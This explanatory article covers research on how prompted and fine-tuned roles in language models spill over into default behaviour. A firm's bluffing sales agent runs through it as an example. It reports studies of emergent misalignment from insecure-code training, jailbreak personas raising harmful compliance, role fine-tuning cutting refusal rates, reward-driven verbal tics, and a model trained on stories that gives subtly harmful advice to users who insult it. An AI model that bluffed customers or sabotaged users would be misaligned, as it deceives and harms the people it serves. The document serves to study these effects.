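# Why prompted roles and fine-tuned roles generalize differently in language models

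## What are a prompted role and a fine-tuned role?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that act on someone's behalf, and for many of these jobs they want the model to play a role, such as a tutor, a harsh reviewer or the villain in a game. A developer can create a prompted role by writing it into the text the model reads before it answers, or a fine-tuned role by training the model on examples of the role's behavior, which changes the model itself. The two may be impossible to tell apart while the role is in use. Once the prompt is removed, a prompted role largely disappears, but a fine-tuned role sometimes appears in conversations where nobody asked for it. Spillover is behavior that a model learned in a role and that appears where the role does not apply.

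Suppose a firm that sells used machinery wants a software agent to haggle with buyers and to bluff, either by claiming a rival offer that doesn't exist or by naming a "lowest price" that is not the lowest. The firm could tell an ordinary model to bluff, or it could train a model on a few thousand transcripts in which sellers bluff. Both agents will invent rival bidders. What happens when the firm's staff use the same two models to draft a safety notice?

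Long before computers, people asked whether acting in a role changes how someone behaves outside it. Some professions call for conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. A salesman misleads customers, for example, and a defence lawyer tries to discredit a witness he privately believes. The usual excuse is that this conduct is part of the job and stays there, but people worry that someone who acts amorally all week at work becomes a somewhat worse person outside it. Some philosophers think that repeated conduct hardens into character, a process they call habituation. Situationists think that conduct depends far more on the situation than on character.

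### Weights and context

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is called a weight. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for a particular task. Post-training then refines the base model.

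Two methods of post-training matter for roles. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, such as the firm's bluffing transcripts, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule rewards some and penalises others, and the high-scoring kind becomes more frequent. Suppose the firm has no transcripts, so it lets the agent haggle with simulated buyers and scores it on the price. If bluffs raise the price, training will make them more common, so the firm can train a bluffing role into the model without showing it a bluff, asking for one or deciding to create the role.

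The model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies, documents, and web search results. The context often begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that usually comes from the company running the service rather than the user. The prompted agent's system prompt might include instructions to negotiate for the seller and to bluff about rival offers whenever that helps. If the firm then starts a new conversation without those instructions or anything else from the old one, it has exactly the same model as before, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

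The firm can also prompt a role with examples. If it pastes eight bluffing transcripts into the context in place of the instruction, the model may pick up the pattern and continue it, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the weights, so the role is still a prompted one, although the process looks like training and the word "learning" adds to the confusion.

The firm can also combine the two methods by putting its negotiator prompt at the start of every training transcript, so that the weights change while the prompt is in context. The resulting agent has a fine-tuned role with the prompt as its cue, and it is an open question how much of the bluffing depends on that cue. Many of the experiments on spillover train models this way.

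### The default persona

A commercial chat model that gets a question and no role usually answers in its default persona, a recognisable character that is helpful, polite and rather careful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of where this persona comes from. Pre-training text is full of real and fictional people, so a model that predicts the text well has to be able to continue the words of many characters. Post-training then takes one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, offer this as a useful mental model and are unsure how complete it is.

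In their account, the assistant started out as a prompted role. A method from 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant in front of a base model, which then continued in the same manner with no change to its weights. Developers later added training that adjusts the weights towards the same character, so the default persona is now a fine-tuned role, usually a heavily trained one. A firm that trains a model to play a bluffing negotiator is therefore altering a model that has already been trained to play the assistant.

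To measure the default, researchers ask a model questions without assigning it a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with three openly available models in *The Assistant Axis*. They wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. They asked each model every question in 275 roles, using five differently worded prompts per role. For the default, they asked each question four times with a neutral instruction such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. Each model therefore gave 1,200 answers per role and 1,200 for the default. Because the questions were the same, differences between the sets of answers reflect the role, not the subject matter.

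The firm could run a small version of this test by asking both agents, with no system prompt, what to write to a buyer who wants to know whether anyone else has made an offer, when nobody has. Without its prompt, the prompted agent is just the original model. If the fine-tuned agent makes up a rival bidder and the original model does not, training has changed the default persona.

### Two senses of "generalize"

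A behaviour generalizes when a model learns it from some cases and shows it in others. A role can generalize across topics or across contexts. The agent that learned to bluff about machinery generalizes across topics if it also bluffs about salaries or the side effects of a medicine. It generalizes across contexts if it also bluffs when the negotiator prompt is missing or has been replaced by another. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent might bluff on every topic, but only when its prompt is present.

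Prompting can make a model give harmful answers on topics unrelated to the prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Google Gemini model eight pieces of reckless financial advice in its context, presented as examples of how the assistant answers. They then asked it 35 questions, none of them close to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime. A second model judged 28.6% of the answers misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. When the same advice was presented as documents to consult, the figure was 1.1%. Several other models showed no such gap, so the effect is not general.

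Emergent misalignment is the broader phenomenon in which a model learns one narrow bad behaviour and then gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated matters. Researchers first found it after fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a model that had learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

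Their own experiments separate spread across topics from spread across contexts. In one, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, then asked it general questions with and without a system prompt. Without one, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for the answer in a template resembling the code from training, 22.3% of the answers to the same questions were misaligned. The bad behaviour had spread well beyond the topic of code, but hardly at all to contexts unlike the training data. This is conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt shares features with the training data, so a tester who had only tried the model without a system prompt would have passed it.

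Mixing up the two senses makes the literature look contradictory. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) concluded that in-context learning often generalizes more flexibly than fine-tuning, which sounds like the opposite of the claim that fine-tuned roles spread and prompted ones don't. One of their tests used statements about invented celebrities, with the name first and the description second, and the model had to name the celebrity from the description. A model with all the statements in its context scored near the maximum, while a model fine-tuned on them scored near zero.

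There is no conflict, though, because the successful model had the statements in its context when it answered. Without them, a model has only its original weights, and it did little better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues measured how well a model can apply what it has learned to new questions, which is close to measuring spread across topics. They did not test what remains after the context is removed.

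This distinction doesn't explain every disagreement between studies. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages with strict grammars. Fine-tuning did better on test items similar to the training items, and the two methods did equally well on dissimilar items. This seems to conflict with the celebrity result, even though both studies test new items rather than missing prompts. The tasks are very different, which may fully explain the conflict. Neither study provides much evidence about whether an agent that bluffs under one prompt will bluff under another.

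### Training under one prompt and testing under many

To find that out, experimenters usually choose a behaviour and a training prompt, then fine-tune the model on examples that all carry that prompt. They ask the fine-tuned model new questions under the training prompt, under a range of other prompts and with no system prompt, and count how often the behaviour appears in each case. They should also ask the model from before fine-tuning the same questions, because it may already show some of the behaviour.

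Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and all in capital letters, under a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the prompt and gave the model general chat requests, it answered in English, often still in capitals. A prompt that asks for an unwanted trait during training, so that the trait shows less once the prompt is gone, is called an inoculation prompt. Comparing behavior with and without the training prompt also works on commercial products. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI counted a verbal tic both with and without the personality prompt under which it had rewarded the tic.

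A single number can summarise the outcome. Narrowness, in the definition that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts:

narrowness = B(t) − [B(p₁) + B(p₂) + … + B(pₙ)] / n

Here t is the training prompt, p₁ to pₙ are the n other prompts, and B is the share of answers that show the behaviour under a given prompt. All the rates come from the same fine-tuned model. The other prompts exclude any that ask for the behaviour outright. Many models would bluff if told to, even without training on bluffs, so the rate under such a prompt gives little evidence of spread.

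Suppose the firm trains two agents under its negotiator prompt, perhaps on different transcripts, and tests both under five other prompts. The figures are invented.

| System prompt during the test | Agent A bluffs | Agent B bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator (the training prompt) | 90% | 90% |
| None | 35% | 0% |
| Helpful assistant | 35% | 0% |
| Mathematics tutor | 20% | 0% |
| Estate agent | 30% | 70% |
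| Auctioneer | 30% | 80% |
| Average without the training prompt | 30% | 30% |
| Narrowness | 60 points | 60 points |

For both agents the sum is 90 − 30 = 60 points. But agent A has become a worse assistant in general, while agent B bluffs only when the prompt gives it a selling job. The average doesn't show this difference, and it also depends on which prompts the experimenter included. With two more selling jobs on the list, agent B would look much less narrow.

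A low score is ambiguous too. An agent that bluffs 90% of the time under every prompt has a narrowness of zero, and so does an agent that never learned to bluff. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the rate under the training prompt. To judge whether a role has become part of the default persona, we can compare the row with no system prompt to the same row for the untrained model. If the untrained model already bluffed in 25% of its answers without a system prompt, training added only 10 of agent A's 35 percentage points.

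## What remains of a prompted role when the prompt changes?

Nothing remains of a prompted role once all the text that carries it has left the context, because a language model computes the probability of each possible answer only from its weights and the text in its context. If θ is the weights, r the role text and h the rest of the context, the probability of an answer y is p(y | r, h; θ) with the role text and p(y | h; θ) without it. Playing the role does not change θ, so for the same h, the second probability is the same after a thousand sessions as a negotiator as it was before the first.

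Two safety notices written without the negotiator prompt may still differ, because models usually choose among likely continuations partly at random. But bluffing in an earlier conversation can't make a model more likely to bluff in a new one unless it can read the earlier bluffs.

The condition that the rest of the context stays the same often fails in practice. In a running conversation, the context includes replies the model wrote while playing the role. Deleting the system prompt leaves those replies in place, and they may be enough to keep the role going. Only experiments can show how much a given piece of leftover text affects the model's behavior.

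### Removing the prompt but keeping the conversation

A software fault led to one such experiment. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and received short automated check-in messages at set times. In February 2026, it responded to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It also claimed that it could not message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using.

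The agent failed because the software supplied the persona text when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one, while keeping the conversation history. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second. The check-ins had looked like the cause, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the persona text in the system prompt throughout, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

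Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. A session counted as a failure if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the channel, or answered a person with the code word meant for automated checks. Of the 40 sessions without the persona text on later turns, 37 failed, compared with none of the 20 that had it on every turn. Restoring the text brought Paul back in all ten sessions that tested this.

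The conversation history was sometimes enough to maintain the role after the persona text was removed. When the history held an exchange with a person that was full of references to the persona, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions. When it held a single automated check-in, the agent made that mistake in all 10 sessions. The two exchanges differed both in who wrote them and in how much they said about Paul, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

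Some agents also seemed to be back in the role when they were not. In 18 sessions, the user's correction had restored normal conversation, and the agent was then asked "who am I talking to right now?" One answered as Paul and 17 answered as Claude. All 17 agents in the comparison group, which had the persona text throughout, answered as Paul. These counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the raters disagreed. The original scheme gave similar results, with 0 of 18 answering as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 in the comparison group.

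The experiment covered one model in one deployment. The 27,478 characters that remained were the software's own instructions, so it doesn't show what the agent would do with no system prompt. Still, whether the agent answered as Paul depended on the text in its context, and when that text was no longer enough to maintain the role, the agent usually returned to its trained default.

### Bad examples in the context

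Bad examples in the context can also cause emergent misalignment, as the test with reckless financial advice showed. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Afonin and colleagues had found this effect earlier and attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context. Instructions to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

The financial test was part of a larger experiment. Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of eight harmful answers about finance and ten such sets about extreme sports. After each set they put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, once with the answers presented as the assistant's own demonstrations and once as documents. Compared with documents, demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points in finance and 31.6 in sports, and the rate was higher in all twenty sets. To check the judge model, human raters scored 320 of the answers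 without knowing which condition each came from. They found gaps of 31 points in finance and 25 in sports.

Other models reacted less or not at all. "False beliefs" in the table are untrue claims rather than reckless advice.

| Model | Subject of the examples | Answers per condition | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 640 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
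| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extreme sports | 640 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 128 | 10.9% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 128 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 128 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 128 | 6.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 (each) | Finance, false beliefs | 32 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from small screening tests. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would still produce 32 aligned answers in a row about one time in five. Larger tests on openly available Qwen and Mistral models found no consistent gap either, even with 128 examples. Most of those models refused or became incoherent instead of following the pattern.

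The content of the examples matters as well as their presentation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful advice with sound advice of about the same length, the model gave no misaligned answers, even when explicitly invited to continue in the same way. Without such an invitation, harmful answers in the history had little effect on Gemini or Grok, and at most 4.8% of the new answers were misaligned. A few earlier bluffs in a chat log therefore don't necessarily make the model bluff in its next reply.

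Adding examples did not always increase misalignment. In a smaller test on Gemini, about 40% of answers were misaligned after two to eight financial examples, but only 7.8% were after 64. That test used a single set of examples, so the drop could be due to their number, their length or which examples came later. With no examples, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 256 attempts. Prompting does not change the weights, so removing the examples returns the model to its original state.

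### How far text moves a model from its default

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model moves from its default persona when it plays a role. They used the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing text. For each of 275 roles, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model fully played the role. They then subtracted the average over all these fully played roles from the average for the default persona. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its default persona.

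In all three models studied, roles differed most along nearly the same axis. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were towards the other. The default persona was almost at the far end of the consultants' side. A prompt that asks for an ordinary professional therefore moves the model only a short way from its default, and the model often still calls itself an AI. For example, when a prompt told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and a user asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that had developed it.

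Hostile prompts can change a model's behavior much more, even though its weights stay the same. Given only a harmful request, the three models produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When a system prompt also gave them a persona likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Those personas came from a dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat safety training, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday roles.

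Lu and colleagues also tested whether a role affects the answer to a later, unrelated question in the same conversation. The first turn gave the model a role and asked something harmless, and the second asked something harmful. The further the first answer was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance did not fully explain the harmful answers, since a prompted angel and a prompted demon were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more of them. The role request was still in the conversation during the second turn, so one would expect a prompted role to persist.

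Models can also leave their default persona when nobody assigns them a role, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four kinds of conversation. They gave the model under test no system prompt and had other language models play the users. The models stayed near their default when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

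The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The latest message therefore mattered more than momentum from earlier replies, as expected if a conversation leaves no trace except its text. Earlier turns still matter indirectly because they influence what the user writes next.

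Fifteen turns is a short session for a coding agent. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding-agent sessions, some of them thousands of steps long. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the question could not affect the original. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A model asked for its favourite programming language might say it has no preferences after filler, but pick Python after hours of debugging.

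Ding and colleagues scored how models' replies sounded on a scale from 0 to 3, and on one long session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points. This may be compatible with the finding that coding keeps a model near its default, because the scores did not measure activations and the models mostly still identified themselves as AI when asked. The shift also appeared early instead of building up, and text from unrelated sessions produced a similar one. Its size is uncertain. Over the full set of sessions, the main judge model found an average shift of 0.165 points, and the five judge models in the comparison disagreed on its direction.

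Long conversations can also weaken an assigned role. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models followed their assigned persona less closely as a dialogue went on, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same models without a persona. The dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so the role text was still there. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the context grows. If so, a prompted negotiator could gradually stop bluffing during a long haggle, even with its instructions still in place.

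### Does the default limit which roles a model can play?

A prompt may not get a full performance even at the start. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested 18 models on 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. A judge model then listed every lapse from the character and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

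S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of the lapses, Dₘ is the worst single lapse and T is the number of turns the character speaks, which gives longer dialogues a small allowance.

Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between the flawed characters and the egoists, so selfishness lowered scores even without malice. Wording the prompt in the first or third person made little difference, and letting a model reason before it answered did not help.

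*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi et al., 2025), a preprint, argues that safety training suppresses convincing deceit because it rewards honesty and helpfulness. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a scene between two scheming rulers into a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, the best model at villains, wrote it as a battle of wits. Among villains, the preprint reports high penalties for characters described as hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). If the same thing happens in a sales chat, the firm's prompted negotiator might become openly aggressive when it is supposed to bluff.

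But the models may lack the skill to play villains well. A convincing schemer has to conceal a plan while pursuing it, and a weak writer would fall back on shouting too. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection used for the test, so models may have seen fewer of them than of heroes. Some of the penalties fit the safety explanation badly. Yi and colleagues list higher penalties for loyal villains (3.74) and ambitious ones (3.51) than for manipulative villains (3.39) and cruel ones (3.33). It isn't obvious why safety training would make a model play loyalty badly, though the penalty for loyal villains is based on only 23 characters.

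The rankings also don't establish whether safety training makes models worse at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 came second on a leaderboard for general chat and sixteenth for villains, a gap Yi and colleagues attribute to strong safety training. But a model can be good at general chat without being good at fiction, and Yi and colleagues don't single out the two models that scored lowest on villains, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, for strict safety training. A fair test would compare the same model before and after safety training, which the study doesn't do. Under either explanation, a prompt can only produce behavior that the model's weights already allow.

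### How role text outlives a conversation

Starting a new conversation removes a prompted role only if the new context contains none of the old text. Many products carry text over automatically. A memory feature stores details from earlier chats and adds them to later ones. Agents may keep notes and read them at the start of the next job. Software for long tasks replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the text grows too long for the model to read.

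Notes and summaries written under a prompted role can bring the role back after the prompt is removed. If the negotiator's notes include "always mention a competing offer", an agent that reads them next week may start bluffing without the negotiator prompt. A summary can do damage less obviously. If it records that another buyer has offered £40,000 but omits that the agent invented this buyer, a model with no role at all may repeat the lie as fact because it has no sign that the claim is false.

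Ding and colleagues compared models before and after 169 points at which the software had summarised a session. The models' drift from their default tone changed by only 0.03 points on average, within the 0.08 margin set in advance for calling it unchanged, so summarising did not reliably restore the default tone. The summaries may not have carried the drift across, though, because coding text from other sessions produced a similar shift. The study also followed a tone that models had slipped into rather than an assigned role, so it is only indirect evidence about the negotiator.

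Stored text has no effect until the software puts it into the context. Paul's operator still had the persona text, but the agent answered as Claude because the software had stopped sending it. The visible chat may leave out system prompts, memories and notes, so the firm has to inspect everything its software sends to the model to find out whether a role is gone. Fraile Navarro confirmed the fault by recording the full requests.

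A role that returns through stored text is still a prompted role, and deleting the text removes it. Deleting the text is no longer enough if the firm trains a model on the negotiator's transcripts.

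## What does training on a role do to a model's default behaviour?

Training on a role can change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for the role. One of the clearest cases involves ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, wise and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. To make its models better at following that prompt, OpenAI scored their answers with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. According to the company's April 2026 account, the reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

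The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the creatures were mentioned. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By those figures, mentions of "goblin" were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

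Staff then compared answers with and without creature words to the same RL training tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. This explains the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from other conversations. So the company tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

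When two rates grow by the same proportion, the gap between them grows too. Suppose creature words started out in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of other answers, and both rates grew tenfold, to 10% and 0.2%. With only these two conditions, narrowness is the difference between the rates, so it would rise from 0.98 to 9.8 percentage points. The tic would look more closely tied to its prompt than before, even though it had become ten times as common in ordinary chats.

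After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, even though it never had the personality. Deleting the personality's prompt had removed only the mentions that depended on it. To remove the rest, OpenAI had to remove the reward that encouraged them and filter creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the mentions.

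### Direct transfer or reused outputs?

The model's habit of mentioning goblins could have spread to its default persona in two ways. One is direct transfer, in which rewarding the habit under the Nerdy prompt changes the weights so that it also appears under other prompts. The other is reuse of the model's outputs. Developers often train a model on its own earlier outputs, and if those mention goblins, the model learns the habit again, perhaps from examples that don't include the Nerdy prompt.

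OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's outputs are reused as training data. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a verbal tic. The tic becomes more frequent in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs become SFT examples. Training on them makes the tic more frequent still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigation also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

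The firm with the bluffing negotiator could start the same loop by accident if it saved the agent's most successful emails and later used them to teach a general assistant good business writing. The emails would not include the negotiator prompt, so the assistant would learn to invent rival bidders as a normal part of writing a good email.

OpenAI's comparison shows that the tic spread to contexts where it wasn't rewarded, but not whether it spread directly from the reward or through later training on reused outputs. GPT-5.5 doesn't help much either, because goblins in its SFT data could explain its habit, but the Nerdy reward may also have contributed, since training began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI doesn't report the runs needed to separate the two routes, which would train one copy of the model with the reward but no creature words in any later data, and another on the reused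 outputs without the reward.

A controlled experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues shows that a habit of saying "goblin" can spread to other prompts even when a model's outputs are not reused as training data. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word, making a separate copy for each of 15 training prompts. The habit spread broadly when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly did not when it was learned under some of the other prompts. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contained "goblin", while ChatGPT's models were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that only tended to favour goblins. It is still unknown how much of the ChatGPT case was direct transfer.

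### Ninety-five characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether role training makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, one for each English-speaking character in a dataset called RoleBench. The characters include Stephen Hawking and Freddy Krueger, the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*.

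After training, the copies' answers overlapped more with the reference answers for their characters, with the average score rising from 19.62 to 27.32. But the share of harmful requests they refused on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 such requests, fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, or 23.7 percentage points. The paper reports a drop of 24.05%, which is relative to the starting rate.

Models trained to play villains refused the fewest harmful requests. Among ten characters examined more closely, the Freddy Krueger model refused only 23.5% and the model of Gaston, the villain in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%. Ten characters is a small sample, and Zhao, Hu and colleagues admit that sorting them into good and bad is partly subjective.

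Some of the average drop may have little to do with roles. Earlier work cited in the paper found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. This effect can't easily explain the gap between Krueger and Catherine, since both models went through the same kind of training. But measuring how much of the 23.7 points comes from playing a role at all would require a copy trained on the same questions with neutral answers.

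It also matters whether the models were in character when they received the harmful requests. A low refusal rate would show that the default persona had changed only if the context contained no role prompt, because a model prompted to play a villain could comply as part of the role. The study is stronger evidence that role training lowers safety than that the damage appears outside the role.

The proposed remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), looks for the training examples that do the damage. It uses the original model with two different system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to be dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. For each training question x and answer y, SaRFT computes two scores:

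s_role = log [p_role(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [p_unsafe(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

p_role and p_unsafe are the probabilities of the answer under the plain role prompt and the unsafe prompt, and p_ref is its probability with no system prompt. SaRFT flags an example as harmful if s_unsafe is larger than s_role. Because p_ref is in both scores, it cancels out, so an example is flagged if its answer is more likely under the unsafe prompt than under the plain role prompt. This flagged 41% of the examples for Gaston and 20% for Hawking.

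The model then trains on all the examples as usual, but with an added penalty on the flagged ones for moving away from the original model's predictions. The table shows the average refusal rate over AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests, for ten characters per model.

| Model | Before role training | After ordinary role training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
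| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The role-play scores hardly changed, so the safety gain came with little loss in performance. Selecting the examples carefully may matter less than it seems, though. When Zhao, Hu and colleagues applied the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples, Llama's refusal rate still rose from 73.0% to 82.9%. About 10 of the 14 percentage points gained with selected examples therefore came from keeping the model close to the original on some of the data, regardless of which examples were used.

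### Training that names no role

The default persona can also change when the training data don't mention a role. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. This produced the first known case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misaligned on unrelated ones. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

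Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models and trained copies on secure code as a control. Each model answered each of eight open-ended questions 30 times, and a judge model scored the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
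| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The results are clearest for the two GPT models, because training on secure code left their scores intact. Qwen3's results are harder to interpret because its coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. Both copies were therefore often giving muddled answers, which may explain some of the measured loss of alignment.

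Not every model reacts like this. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the coding task, which suggests that stopping training earlier would often prevent it.

The assistant itself did something bad in the insecure-code data, but in *Story Imprinting* (2026) it only wrote stories. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character asks another for advice. In 100 of these, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice. None of the stories is about an AI.

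After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.3% for the original model and 0.9% for a copy trained only on harmless stories. It never sabotaged users who stayed polite, so the default persona had learned both the behaviour and its trigger.

The model could even pick up a preference that no character had stated. In another set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. A Kimi model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

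Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. When the stories gave one quirk to helpful characters and another to dismissive ones, the assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' quirk. But when a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it showed more of the dismissive characters' quirk. Fine-tuning had evidently changed several of the characters the model could play, including its default persona.

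### What happens to the other characters?

Harmful training might make every character the model plays somewhat worse, which one could call persona corruption. It might instead leave most of them unchanged and shift the model's default towards a nastier one. Or it might weaken the model's ability to tell characters apart.

There is some evidence that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's default assistant persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared the activations of four open models before and after such fine-tuning. Patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, and those linked to the assistant's identity grew weaker.

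In preliminary measurements on open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the assistant and the unprompted default often shifted further than other roles, especially in the most misaligned models of each family. The other roles shifted in much the same direction, so persona corruption and a shift in the default may occur together. These measurements cover only three to five fine-tuned models per family. Harmless fine-tuning also shifted the roles, so a shift alone does not indicate corruption.

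Costa and Vicente tested whether the characters a model plays become less distinct, an effect they call persona-model collapse. They had each model play 100 personas, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and rate 30 statements from a moral values questionnaire from 0 to 5 as each persona. They asked for each rating ten times.

Models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, which rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers from the same persona also varied more when a question was repeated. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers. It fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so most of the drop came with fine-tuning on either kind of code. When repeated answers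 varied, they usually differed by one point after secure code and often by two or more after insecure code.

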